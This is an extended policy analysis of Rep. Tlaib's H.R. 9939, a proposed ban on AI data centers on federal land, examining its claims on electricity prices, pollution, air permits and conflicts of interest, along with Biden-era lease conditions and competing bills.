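Most of the charges that Tlaib and her endorsers make against President Trump concern AI data centers in general, and only a few concern federal land. In her July 23 release, Tlaib argues that data centers raise energy costs and pollute, that the President is corrupt, and that the Pentagon is handing military decisions to technology companies. She also says that BLM approved the Townsite data center without public input and that the Energy Department is promoting as many as 16 sites. Both claims are accurate, though the department has so far announced very large campuses at only three sites.

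### Where the 267 percent comes from

Tlaib says data centers "can increase energy costs by as much as 267%". The figure is a rise in wholesale prices, which utilities and other large buyers pay for power. Most readers would take it as a rise in what households pay, because she goes on to talk about her constituents' utility bills.

The figure comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg analysis of prices at tens of thousands of places across the country. Bloomberg found that power near some data centers cost as much as 267 percent more than five years earlier, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). These were wholesale prices from the data company Grid Status, and utilities don't necessarily pass the whole increase on to consumers, as Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring up to 267%* notes.

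The 267 percent figure is the top of the range, not a typical increase. Futurism's *Power Play* gives the starting point as 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and natural gas was unusually cheap, so almost any later year looks expensive by comparison. A price rise near a data center also isn't necessarily due to the data center. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) repeats the figure but adds that many other things raise power prices, including the cost of maintaining the system.

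A household's electricity bill covers local power lines and other costs as well as wholesale power. If wholesale power made up 40 percent of the bill, and the utility passed on all of a 267 percent increase in its price, the bill would rise by about 107 percent. The household increases in Bloomberg's examples were smaller. The electricity costs of a man living on disability payments had risen by 80 percent in three years, and the bill of a woman in Arlington, Virginia, had risen by more than 25 percent. Average US electricity prices rose by about 29 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026).

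Tlaib could have made an accurate claim by adding "wholesale" and "in some places over five years".

### Data centers and household bills

A large data center can raise or lower household electricity bills. In a competitive wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. A large data center can force the operator to call on a costlier plant, which raises the price for everyone. But it can also lower other customers' bills by paying a share of the utility's fixed costs, such as the cost of power lines.

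Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed costs average 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $100 million a year to the utility's fixed costs, the average falls to 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to 10.8 cents.

*Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, reports that growing demand at the state level has usually gone along with lower prices, and that large data center loads don't appear to change this pattern. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds that prices have tended to rise less, in percentage terms, where data centers have grown more. This correlation is weak evidence that data centers lower bills, because companies may choose states where power is cheap.

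Local evidence, however, suggests that data centers raise electricity prices. A Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in retail rates after the first data center arrived in a county, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). E3, an energy consultancy, cautions that the effect of today's much larger clusters needs further study. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite data in which wholesale prices near data centers were up to 20 percent higher than in places more than 150 miles away. This figure is a better guide to data centers' effect on local prices than the 267 percent figure because it compares nearby places with distant ones.

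The strongest evidence for Tlaib comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year. PJM's independent market monitor says data centers added $16.1 billion to the cost of two of these auctions, according to Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025). That is roughly $120 a year for two years for each of the about 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses will pay part of it.

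The auction price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026. That increase of more than 1,000 percent is an even worse guide to household bills than the figure Tlaib cited. PJM's total wholesale cost, a broader measure, averaged 13.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up 76 percent from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), which attributes the increase to data centers.

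*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models how 371 announced data center projects, which would need 38.9 GW by 2030, would affect household electricity costs in Texas. In one representative case, costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and charges for new transmission lines caused the rest. The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers. The forecast assumes that companies build everything they have announced, which they probably won't.

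Whether households pay also depends on how regulators divide the costs. According to an analysis cited by Rivera Rivota and colleagues, customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects to connect data centers. They also describe a study more favorable to data centers that found a typical 100 MW center paid its utility about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. That surplus could lower other customers' bills. Google's charitable arm helped fund their review, but they present both sides.

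Tlaib also accuses the administration of wanting to put "heavier cost burdens" on working people. The administration's stated policy is the opposite, and in January 2026 it and 13 governors pressed the grid operator PJM to have technology companies bid on 15-year contracts that would pay for new power plants. But President Trump is also speeding up data center construction, and households could still pay more if demand for power grows faster than supply.

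This is a risk at Portsmouth because Ohio is in PJM's grid region. If SB Energy's data center there starts running well before its new power plants do, PJM's other customers could face higher prices in the meantime.

### Air pollution

Tlaib says her constituents don't want data centers near them, and most Americans seem to agree. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) cites a May Gallup poll in which about 70 percent opposed having one in their area, most often because of its effects on the environment and resources. Tlaib lists noise, light, air and water pollution but gives no figures. The Public Health Communications Collaborative advises health officials that a data center's effects depend on its location, design and energy source.

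A data center's air pollution depends mostly on where its electricity comes from. If it runs on grid power, it emits little on site except when its backup generators run. Most of the pollution comes from power plants, which may be in another county or state. A data center with its own gas turbines emits nitrogen oxides on site, and these gases irritate the lungs and help form smog.

Catalytic equipment can cut a turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions by up to about 90 percent, so a plant that emits 50 tons a year with it might emit as much as 500 tons without it. The dispute over air pollution is sharpest over the temporary turbines that companies sometimes bring in because they can't get grid power soon enough. Elon Musk's xAI faces litigation over such turbines near the Tennessee-Mississippi border.

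In Texas, a permit for the power developer VoltaGrid caps its nitrogen oxide emissions at 49.97 tons a year, just under the 50 tons at which stricter rules apply in that area. The cap does not measure how much pollution nearby residents breathe. Three advocacy groups have threatened to sue, alleging that companies are dividing or limiting projects to stay under the threshold.

The gas plants planned for federal land would be far larger. Portsmouth alone would have 9.2 GW of gas-fired capacity, so Tlaib's concern about air quality is reasonable there even if every turbine has good pollution controls.

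### Water, noise and light

A data center's water use depends mainly on its cooling system. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that used 167 MW around the clock and got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.6 million gallons a day. Townsite would also use up to 167 MW, but it plans to recirculate its coolant and use only about 2,000 gallons a day. That is about 800 times less, so a general claim that data centers use enormous amounts of water isn't very informative.

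Recirculating systems usually use more electricity, particularly in hot weather, because they cool the liquid with fans and chillers. If a gas or nuclear plant supplies that electricity, the plant itself may evaporate water.

Tlaib's charge is about water pollution, not water use. When water evaporates from a cooling tower, it leaves behind salts and treatment chemicals, which the operator must flush out and dispose of. A closed system avoids most of this but can leak antifreeze. Federal and state wastewater rules apply in both cases.

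TechRadar compares the noise of gas turbines to that of an international airport and says the turbines make people nearby sick, but it gives no measurements. The comparison means little without a distance, because in open country the noise from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a data center's ten turbines together produced 90 decibels at 100 feet, the level at half a mile would be about 62 decibels, similar to a conversation but lasting all night. At three miles, the distance from Townsite to the nearest homes, it would be about 46. Hills, walls and wind would change these numbers.

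Noise is therefore a stronger argument against data centers near housing, including housing on military bases, than against remote ones. Tlaib says the bill would protect military families from pollution, but she names only water and light pollution.

A lit data center adds little to the glow of a city, but in a desert it can be the brightest thing for miles and may disturb nocturnal animals and spoil the view of the stars. On a military base, it could also interfere with night training. Shielded lamps and motion sensors would prevent much of this at little cost, so light pollution alone is a weak reason for a ban.

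### The Clean Air Act rule

Tlaib claims in her release that the Pentagon's data centers "could be built without Clean Air Act permits" under a new rule that "revokes environmental protections". She doesn't name the rule, but she most likely means a change that EPA proposed in May 2026 to New Source Review, which requires companies to get a permit before building a large new source of air pollution. The change was not yet in force when she introduced her bill. The public had until June 29 to comment (EPA 2026), and Harder still described it as a proposal in September.

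The proposal would let a company install utility connections, concrete pads and some types of buildings while it waits for its permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers*. The requirements for equipment that emits pollution would stay the same, the law firm Sidley explains in *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026).

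Companies can already do much of this. In September 2025, EPA issued guidance that lets them construct a building's foundations, steel frame and outer walls before they have the permit, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. Until they have it, they still can't install turbines, generators, or the foundations and pipes for that equipment.

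A company could finish its computer halls while the state considered its permit application, but it couldn't install the gas turbines until it had the permit. "Without permits" is therefore accurate for the building but not for the machines that pollute. TechRadar went further than Tlaib and reported that the military's data centers could avoid the Clean Air Act altogether, with no consideration of local health risks, but the proposal would not allow that.

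The change could still weaken protection in practice, because a state may find it harder to refuse a permit or insist on a different layout once a company has spent several hundred million dollars on the site. A group of states opposes the proposal. In its comments, the California Attorney General's office (2026) wrote that EPA was abandoning an interpretation it had held for nearly fifty years.

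Another EPA plan would fit Tlaib's charge better. John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, says the agency is considering whether to treat some temporary gas turbines as mobile equipment. Those turbines might then not need some of the permits that fixed power plants need. EPA prepared for this in a January 2026 rule, which would exclude portable turbines from its standards for fixed ones if the agency later adopts separate standards for them. EPA also acknowledged air quality concerns where a company runs many portable turbines in one place.

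Two other changes are narrower:

- **Public comment.** EPA has proposed dropping the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for smaller pollution sources, which would leave the decision to states and local regulators. This could make it harder for people to learn about a planned data center and comment on it, according to PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026).
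- **Off-grid power plants.** In July, EPA (2026) issued guidance that its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, does not apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid. It announced this four days after Tlaib introduced her bill.

The EPA says it is speeding up permits without weakening environmental protection. When Harder asked the White House whether pollution might increase, a spokesperson talked about economic growth and competition with China instead.

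None of these changes applies only to the military or federal land. An older provision of the Clean Air Act is closer to what Tlaib fears. It lets the President exempt a federal agency's own pollution source from many of the act's requirements, for up to a year at a time, if doing so is in the country's "paramount interest". A President could try to use it for a government-owned data center on a base, but not for a private one.

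### Burgum's investments and the word "corrupt"

Tlaib called the President "corrupt" but did not mention any bribe, investment or favor. The most detailed reporting on the subject appeared more than three months later, in November, and is about Trump's officials.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum leads the White House's push for AI infrastructure and oversees BLM. Much of his fortune is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he helped found, according to *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026). Save Our Parks, a public lands advocacy group, estimates that between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of his fortune is in AI companies. The range is wide because officials don't have to disclose exact values. The group used the companies' marketing materials to decide which ones counted as AI companies.

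Bot Mutiny's *Burgum AI Investments and Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) cites ProPublica's finding that Burgum also made between $2.5 million and $15.1 million in 2025 from selling stakes in AI companies. Before the Senate confirmed him, he agreed to resign his positions at Arthur Ventures.

Burgum says his ethics and financial reporting are "clean as a whistle". He says he invested in software companies before they turned to AI and doesn't know all their names. The Interior Department told ProPublica that he had met his ethics obligations and that any suggestion his investments drive his decisions was "false and completely unsupported".

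Burgum's reply about software companies is partly persuasive. Many software companies now advertise AI features, and a small one that rents its computing would gain very little from one more data center in Nevada. A stake in a company applying for BLM land would be a much more serious conflict. But Burgum is promoting the whole industry, which could benefit his investments even if none of the companies builds on federal land. Not knowing the companies' names doesn't remove the conflict, since he knows he owns a large share of a technology investment firm.

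ProPublica also found that hundreds of Trump's political appointees, or their spouses, had financial ties to AI companies and data center developers, Olalde reported. That number includes people who only own stock, and a few shares in a large technology company are a much weaker tie than part ownership of a developer. The EPA and the Agriculture Department said that their appointees had followed lawyers' guidance.

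These findings show that officials could profit from the policies they carry out. They don't show that any official approved a data center for personal gain, which is what most people mean by corruption. They also don't show that the President has profited from one on federal land. The main federal conflict-of-interest law bars executive officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it exempts the President.

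The Climate Justice Alliance similarly calls data center construction a "giveaway for Big Tech". A giveaway would be hard to prove on BLM land, where companies generally pay market value, but is possible at Paducah, where the Energy Department can charge less. Publishing the leases would help settle the question.

### Military decisions and technology companies

Tlaib says her bill would make it harder for the administration "to outsource military decisions to Big Tech companies". The release calls the hardware and software the Pentagon wants "largely untested" but cites no evidence. Win Without War adds that these systems would speed up war-making and make the Pentagon defer more to the technology industry.

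Banning AI data centers on federal land could slow the military's use of AI. The Pentagon would have to find private sites for the data centers it wants to build with the $29.5 billion it has requested, and secure them well enough for classified work. With less computing power, the military might have fewer AI systems, at least for a few years.

But who makes a military decision depends on how well the Pentagon tests its software, whether a person has to approve a strike, and what its contracts let the companies control, not on the amount of computing in a building. A commander could rely too heavily on an AI system that runs on a few racks, or use a very large one only to schedule repairs. H.R. 9939 doesn't seem to address testing, strike approval, or contract terms.

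The ban could even make the Pentagon more dependent on technology companies. The government would own the AI Arsenal's computers, so it could replace a software supplier and keep the machines. If it had to rent computing on private land, a company would own the building and the hardware, and could raise its prices or refuse certain kinds of work. The Pentagon would struggle to move quickly.

Tlaib has a better case against the commercial data centers that companies want to build on bases. A base that relies on a tenant for rent or a new substation has a reason to keep the tenant happy. The ban would prevent that dependence, though the Pentagon would probably still buy AI services from the same few companies.

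### Which harms depend on federal land

If Congress banned AI data centers from federal land, developers would cancel some projects and move others to private land. Moving a project would prevent only the harms that come from the government's role as landlord.

| Harm | Would it follow a data center to private land? |
|---|---|
| Higher regional electricity prices | Yes, if it stays on the same grid |
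| Pollution from gas turbines | Yes, often with more people nearby |
| Water use | Yes, depending on the cooling system and local supply |
| Noise and light | Yes, but with different neighbors |
| Construction before an air permit | Yes |
| Military reliance on technology companies | Yes, and it might increase |
| Damage to wildlife habitat | Often, though a developed site would have less to lose |
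| Loss of public access to land | Mostly no |
| Approval without local zoning | No |
| Cheap federal leases | No |
| Officials awarding land while holding AI investments | No, but they could still favor the industry in other ways |

The harms to people's health and bills mostly don't depend on whether a data center is on federal land, while the harms that do are mostly about fairness and public control. Food & Water Watch's objection to building on "sensitive public lands" applies well to the tortoise habitat at Townsite, but less well to Paducah, where the land is already contaminated and building on farmland instead might do more damage.

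Moving data centers to private land would give towns their zoning powers back, but opponents could lose the federal review requirement that the Townsite appeals relied on.

The effect on electricity prices depends on how many projects developers would cancel. If SB Energy moved its 10 GW campus from Portsmouth to private land elsewhere in Ohio, the campus would draw the same power from the same regional grid, PJM. If the company cancelled the project because it couldn't find another site with enough power, PJM wouldn't have to meet that demand, but its customers would also lose any surplus from the new gas plants.

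## The case for using federal land, and for conditions instead of a ban

The White House, House Republicans and the AI industry don't seem to have replied publicly to H.R. 9939, perhaps because it had little chance of passing. The closest thing to a reply is criticism of Sanders's nationwide moratorium. Burgum said a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China, and Sen. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. That argument is weaker against Tlaib's ban, because companies could still build on the 72 percent of the country's land that isn't federal.

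The administration has also attacked opponents of data centers in general. On August 31, President Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor" (Our Public Lands and Waters, 2026, *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands*). Burgum has called worries about water a "red herring" and blamed "foreign source dark money" for the opposition, the Center for Western Priorities reports. He has a point about water at Townsite, which would use little once running. But foreign money can hardly explain a national poll from late August in which 51 percent of Americans said new data centers were bad for the country and 20 percent said they were good.

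### Speed

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) that access to energy had become a critical bottleneck for American data centers, partly because permits take so long. It warned that companies would increasingly build abroad if this continued. It recommended that the Energy Department keep offering its land and make environmental reviews more predictable. The AI company Anthropic made a more modest case that year, saying developers should have the option of building on federal land where this helps them get permits.

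On federal land, a company that wants to build quickly can find a large tract with a single owner and perhaps no local zoning, but building there usually requires a federal environmental review.

So far, the program has been slow. The Energy Department originally wanted data centers running on its land by the end of 2027 (Independent Women, *DOE Exploring Data Centers on Federal Lands*, 2025). Paducah won't open before 2028, and the Portsmouth campus will take six years to build (Shillcock, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*, 2026). Some of the Portsmouth buildings could open earlier, but in late August 2026 the department was still working to complete and sign the leases at both sites.

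The Department of Energy has also stopped pursuing Oak Ridge, one of the four sites it picked to offer first. In October 2025 it asked companies for proposals to build on two tracts there, 95 and 150 acres. It received some by the December deadline but is turning them down, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said the department would focus on Ohio and Kentucky, gave no other reason, and didn't rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

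The Interior Department has made even less progress. BLM withdrew its only approval, and the order for officials to identify land for AI data centers was still being reported as news in September 2026, more than a year after Trump told the department to offer sites.

Bazilian and Owens (2026) argue in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* that a federal site removes one bottleneck but leaves harder ones, including the lease, the environmental review, the power supply and the financing. The record so far supports them, since nobody has yet shown that building on federal land is faster than building on private land. The record doesn't show that it is slower either, because campuses this large take years anywhere and the gas plant at Paducah might take just as long on a nearby farm.

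### China and national security

At his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025, Burgum said that if America's adversaries "manufacture" more intelligence than the United States does, it will affect every job, company and industry, Olalde reports. Many opponents of data centers on federal land might agree, but that counts against H.R. 9939 only if the ban would reduce computing in the United States or send some of it abroad.

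A ban would probably reduce the country's computing power somewhat, or at least delay some of it, without deciding the contest with China. The three Energy Department campuses could draw 12.8 GW, about a third of what the data centers announced in Texas would need by 2030. Companies would build part of that capacity on private land instead, but few private sites could take a 10 GW campus like Portsmouth.

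The case for putting a data center on a military base also depends on what its computers would do. One that trains an advanced model for the Pentagon has a much better claim to a guarded site than one that serves shopping recommendations. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that where to build the most advanced AI data centers is becoming a strategic choice, and examines which facilities and kinds of work could go to which countries, and on what conditions. The same approach would help in deciding what to allow on military bases.

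CNAS expects data centers to become prime targets for theft and sabotage as AI grows more powerful, and thinks Energy Department land offers a unique chance to protect them. This is a good argument about intruders, but a fence doesn't stop someone from copying a model over the network or bribing an employee. Protection against those threats depends on the security rules in the lease, so CNAS urged the department to develop controls stricter than ordinary commercial standards. A commercial tenant also brings more outside workers onto a base and adds a building that an enemy might want to attack.

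### Old industrial sites and existing power lines

The case for using federal land is strongest at the old uranium plants at Paducah and Portsmouth. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) promotes data centers as a way to put contaminated land back into productive use. Nobody will build houses on most of either site, and SB Energy has promised to help pay for the clean-up at Portsmouth. A ban that exempted such sites would still cover nearly all of what the conservation groups want to protect.

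But old industrial land can have other uses. At Oak Ridge, 83 of the 150 acres in one tract belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, on the site of a plant that enriched uranium for atomic bombs. The department's spokesman listed defense, science and other industry as possible uses for the land it is cleaning up. The argument also doesn't apply to Townsite, which is desert tortoise habitat.

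Enriching uranium takes a lot of electricity, so the old plants also had strong connections to the grid. C3 Newsmag, a conservative outlet, extends this argument to military bases and national laboratories, which it describes as secure, connected to the grid and full of unused land. But a base's grid connection may be far too small for a data center. For example, a base that draws 30 MW can't supply a 300 MW data center without new lines or a new power plant.

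The Army seems to recognize this. In November 2026 it offered companies land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. It prefers projects that combine a power plant with a data center and will consider a power plant alone. The notice reads, "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered", according to Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*. The Army may also want the extra power for itself, but the condition suggests that space is easier to find on a base than spare electricity.

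### Jobs, taxes and rent

Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the government is using federal land to add power plants, create jobs and win the AI race, according to *Trump administration repurposes federal land*. Jobs are the most tangible benefit for the towns involved. SB Energy estimates that Portsmouth would eventually have about 2,500 permanent jobs paying an average of $110,000, according to a draft agreement published by Pike County (2026). Those wages would total $275 million a year in a county of about 27,000 people.

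Data centers employ few people for their cost, however. The companies plan to invest $167 million for each of Paducah's 600 permanent jobs. If a ban moved a campus to private land, most of its jobs would move too. The country would lose few of those jobs, but a town like Piketon, where the Portsmouth plant is, could lose them all.

The draft agreement, dated November 18, also shows what a county can negotiate. Pike County would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay $120 million over the first few years, whether or not any building was operating, and then about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. The payments would total $1.5 billion with all 17 planned buildings, or about $526 million with only five.

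This is a lot of money for a rural county and its schools, but it may be a poor deal. At the construction cost assumed in the earlier 100 MW example, a 10 GW campus would cost about $120 billion, excluding servers. If Ohio counted only a quarter of that as taxable property, the annual payments of $92 million for all 17 buildings would be about 0.3 percent of that taxable value, while property tax in Ohio is commonly more than 1 percent. County officials asked for public comments before reaching a final agreement, so the terms could still improve.

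The benefit from rent is harder to judge. C3 Newsmag says leasing out bases and laboratories would bring in money for taxpayers, but the Energy Department hasn't announced the rent at Paducah, and it could be below market value.

### Biden's terms for building on federal land

Supporters of a middle position want the government to allow data centers on federal land in exchange for promises it couldn't easily get from companies building on private land. President Biden tried this in Executive Order 14141, which he signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office.

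Biden directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites, if possible, for "frontier" data centers, meaning ones that could train models about as good as the best available. They were to favor sites near communities that wanted a data center and avoid areas with persistently bad air. BLM was to find land for the clean power plants that would serve these data centers. At Townsite, the Trump administration instead replaced a solar farm on BLM land with a data center.

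The table compares the terms of Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), with those of the Trump order that replaced it.

| Subject | Biden's Order 14141 | Trump's Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean power | Enough new clean power to match the data center's use every hour | No requirement |
| Cost | Company pays for reviews, power lines, eventual removal and fair market rent | Left to existing leasing laws |
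| Labor | A factor in choosing companies | No requirement |
| Security | Cyber, physical and supply-chain standards, and checks on investors | Military leases subject to "security and force protection considerations" |
| Evaluation of AI models | Agreement to cooperate with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |

Clean power was the most demanding term. Biden required companies to match a data center's electricity use with clean power every hour, not just over the year. A 100 MW data center running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. A 400 MW solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output produces the same amount, which would be enough to meet an annual requirement. Under the hourly rule, the company would also need at least 1,200 megawatt-hours of storage or another clean source to get through a 12-hour night. Nuclear plants counted as clean, as did gas plants that captured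 at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide, but ordinary gas plants did not.

"Cost" covered nearly everything that other customers or taxpayers might otherwise have to pay. It included "decommissioning", so a company would have had to pay to take down its data center. Applicants also had to explain how they would avoid raising their neighbors' electricity bills, and the departments were to weigh those plans when choosing among applicants.

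Labor standards worked the same way. Applicants had to submit a labor plan, and the departments were to consider whether it included measures such as prevailing wages, registered apprentices and a project labor agreement, which is a contract signed with unions before hiring begins. The order didn't make any of these a term of the lease, so a company with a weak labor plan could still have won on other grounds.

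**Security** rules covered the models as well as the buildings. The company had to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. It also had to disclose its investors and limit the role of any the government considered a security risk.

The most unusual lease condition was **model evaluation**. The company had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to cooperate on research and tests of the models it developed or ran at the site. The tests would cover risks to national security and other serious dangers. The lease terms set no consequence for a model that failed, so the institute would have learned about the danger without gaining any clear power to stop the model's release.

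The two secretaries had to impose all these terms only as far as they judged them consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. A secretary who disliked the clean power term could therefore have weakened it without waiting for a new order.

### How the terms disappeared

Scientific American questioned how much influence the order would have once Trump took office. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, soon recommended replacing it. Its *Developing an AI Action Plan* proposed a similar order that dropped the clean energy requirements and added "Special Compute Zones" on federal land for clusters of 5 GW or more. Independent Women, a conservative advocacy group, likewise argued that data centers should use the cheapest reliable power instead of sources the government picked.

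Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, in a single sentence of Executive Order 14318. He didn't create the special zones, but he dropped the clean power terms and all the other terms. The White House said Biden's order would have burdened data centers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". That description is fair about climate, but the lease terms contained no diversity requirement. The White House didn't mention that the revocation also removed the security standards and model evaluations.

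Biden's terms had probably never bound a company. He wanted the departments to choose winners by June 30, 2025, but the Energy Department announced its first very large campus in March 2026, eight months after Trump's order. A President can revoke an executive order in a day but can't simply rewrite a signed lease. If companies had signed leases on Biden's terms in time, those terms would still be in force unless both sides agreed to change them.

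### The AI Now Institute's two positions

The AI Now Institute prefers a ban. In *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*, it argues that there is little reason to hand public land to private technology firms, because the AI boom has no clear public benefit and nobody has resolved how to supply data centers reliably. Its ban would also cover whatever supports a private data center, including gas pipelines, backup power and off-site energy projects.

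If Congress won't pass a ban, the institute proposes these conditions:

- **Public ownership.** Public research institutions would own and run the data centers, which couldn't support weapons research, fossil fuel extraction or immigration enforcement, among other things.
- **Renewable power at all hours.** Oil, gas and nuclear power wouldn't qualify, and diesel backup generators would be illegal.
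- **State and local approval.** Communities could reject a data center that drew on resources such as a public aquifer or regional power lines and didn't meet their standards.
- **Payments in place of tax.** These would equal the full value of the property tax and other taxes that the site would otherwise owe, including tax on computers and electricity.
- **Monthly reports** to a federal agency responsible for enforcing the rules.

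For a technology company, the conditions would still amount to a ban, since it couldn't own anything it built. They make more sense as a plan for public research computing, which Congress would have to pay for. Their power requirements are stricter than Biden's, which allowed nuclear plants, and would rule out the gas plants at all three of the Energy Department's planned campuses.

Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer mainly simulates nuclear weapons. If the rule on weapons research applied to existing machines, the laboratory could keep El Capitan but not use it for that work.

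The tax condition is easier to defend. Many states can tax a private tenant on public land, which the AI Now Institute overlooks when it says such land isn't subject to state and local taxes. But if the government owned the data center, it would be exempt, and the county would need the payments. The condition would also prevent counties from competing to offer the biggest tax break, as may happen around Portsmouth.

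### Would a ban give up too much?

The case for conditions is that a ban would presumably push more data centers onto private land, where the federal government couldn't use a lease to ask their owners for clean power or access to their models. None of Wyoming's data center developments are on public land, according to Cowboy State Daily, although the federal government owns nearly half the state. Meta is building on about 960 acres in a Cheyenne business park, and a project linked to Google has a 716-acre site south of the city. The state could still set terms for the electricity such projects use.

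If companies can easily find private land, a ban will mostly move data centers there, but conditions won't achieve much either, because companies that dislike them can also build on private land. The government can ask for a lot only when its land offers something scarce, such as a very large site or a chance to open sooner.

In the earlier example of a 100 MW campus, the company expected profits with a present value of $4.56 billion. Opening a year sooner would add roughly $456 million to that, at the same discount rate of 10 percent. Suppose that, as a condition of using federal land, the company had to match its electricity use with clean power every hour, and that this cost an extra $20 per megawatt-hour. That would come to $17.5 million a year, or a present value of about $133 million over 15 years. A company that was sure of saving a year should accept the condition, but one that expected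 to save only three months, worth about $110 million, should build on private land instead.

So Biden's approach depends on federal land being faster, which the program hasn't yet shown. The Army's offer will be a useful test. The Army is requiring new power plants in exchange for 25-year leases, with a possible extension, and proposals are due by January 18, 2027. Strong bids would show that the government has more bargaining power than skeptics think, and that it could probably have asked for cleaner power or outside tests of AI models too.

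Supporters of a ban can answer that the government will bargain for good terms only if it wants them. Trump dropped Biden's terms after six months, and an agency that wants a data center built may not enforce the promises in its own lease. If a company fell behind on clean power, for instance, the agency might agree to a lease amendment that few people would read. A ban is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a site has a data center on it.

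The fate of Biden's order is a better argument against executive orders than against conditions. Congress could write the conditions into a statute, and a President would then need Congress to repeal them, as with Tlaib's ban. It could also require agencies to publish every lease and amendment, let neighbors sue when a company breaks its promises, and make companies deposit the cost of removal before they start building. Those rules would be harder to draft than a ban and would take more people to enforce. But they would allow a data center at a place like Paducah, where the land is already contaminated and the government will be paying for the clean-up for years.

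## Other bills for a ban, and what Congress has done with them

After Tlaib introduced H.R. 9939, two Oregon Democrats proposed narrower bans that cover only public lands. Sen. Ron Wyden introduced his bill on September 30, 2026, and Rep. Maxine Dexter introduced hers, H.R. 11002, on November 11. The moratorium Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed is older and much broader, since it would also stop construction on private land. Neither chamber has passed any of these bills, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

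### How the bills differ

The details of the two newer bills come from *Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026) and *Dexter Bill Would Ban Data Center Construction on National Forest* (DataCenterFeed, 2026), an AI-drafted trade article that quotes Dexter's text.

| | Land covered | Facilities covered | Existing sites | Sale or transfer | Duration |
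|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9939 (Tlaib) | All federal land, including military bases | Large AI data centers and associated infrastructure | Shut down and removed | Apparently no rule | Permanent |
| Wyden's bill | Public lands | New data centers and associated infrastructure | Apparently not affected | Barred if the purpose is a new data center | No end date announced |
| H.R. 11002 (Dexter) | Forest Service and Interior Department land | Data centers of any kind and size | Not affected | Land returns to public ownership if used for a data center without Congress's approval | No end date |
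| Moratorium (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) | All land, public and private | AI data centers, by almost the same test as the June amendment | May keep running but not upgrade | No rule needed, since it covers private land | Until Congress passes certain laws |

Dexter's bill has the widest definition of a data center, taken from a 2007 energy law. It covers any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing and sending digital information, including a room inside a larger building, whether or not it runs AI. The bill would ban a 30 MW site with air cooling, low-power racks and no AI work, which Tlaib's June test would allow. On a literal reading, it would also ban a server room in a new visitor center at a national park, because it has no size threshold, waiver or exemption by type of project. Dexter could easily fix this by setting a minimum size.

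Dexter's bill is narrower than Tlaib's on associated infrastructure. Her press release mentions related infrastructure, but the bill's text prohibits only "the construction of data centers". A utility could therefore run a power line across BLM land to a data center on private land, which H.R. 9939 would probably forbid. A company could also build a gas plant on BLM land and put the data center just over the boundary.

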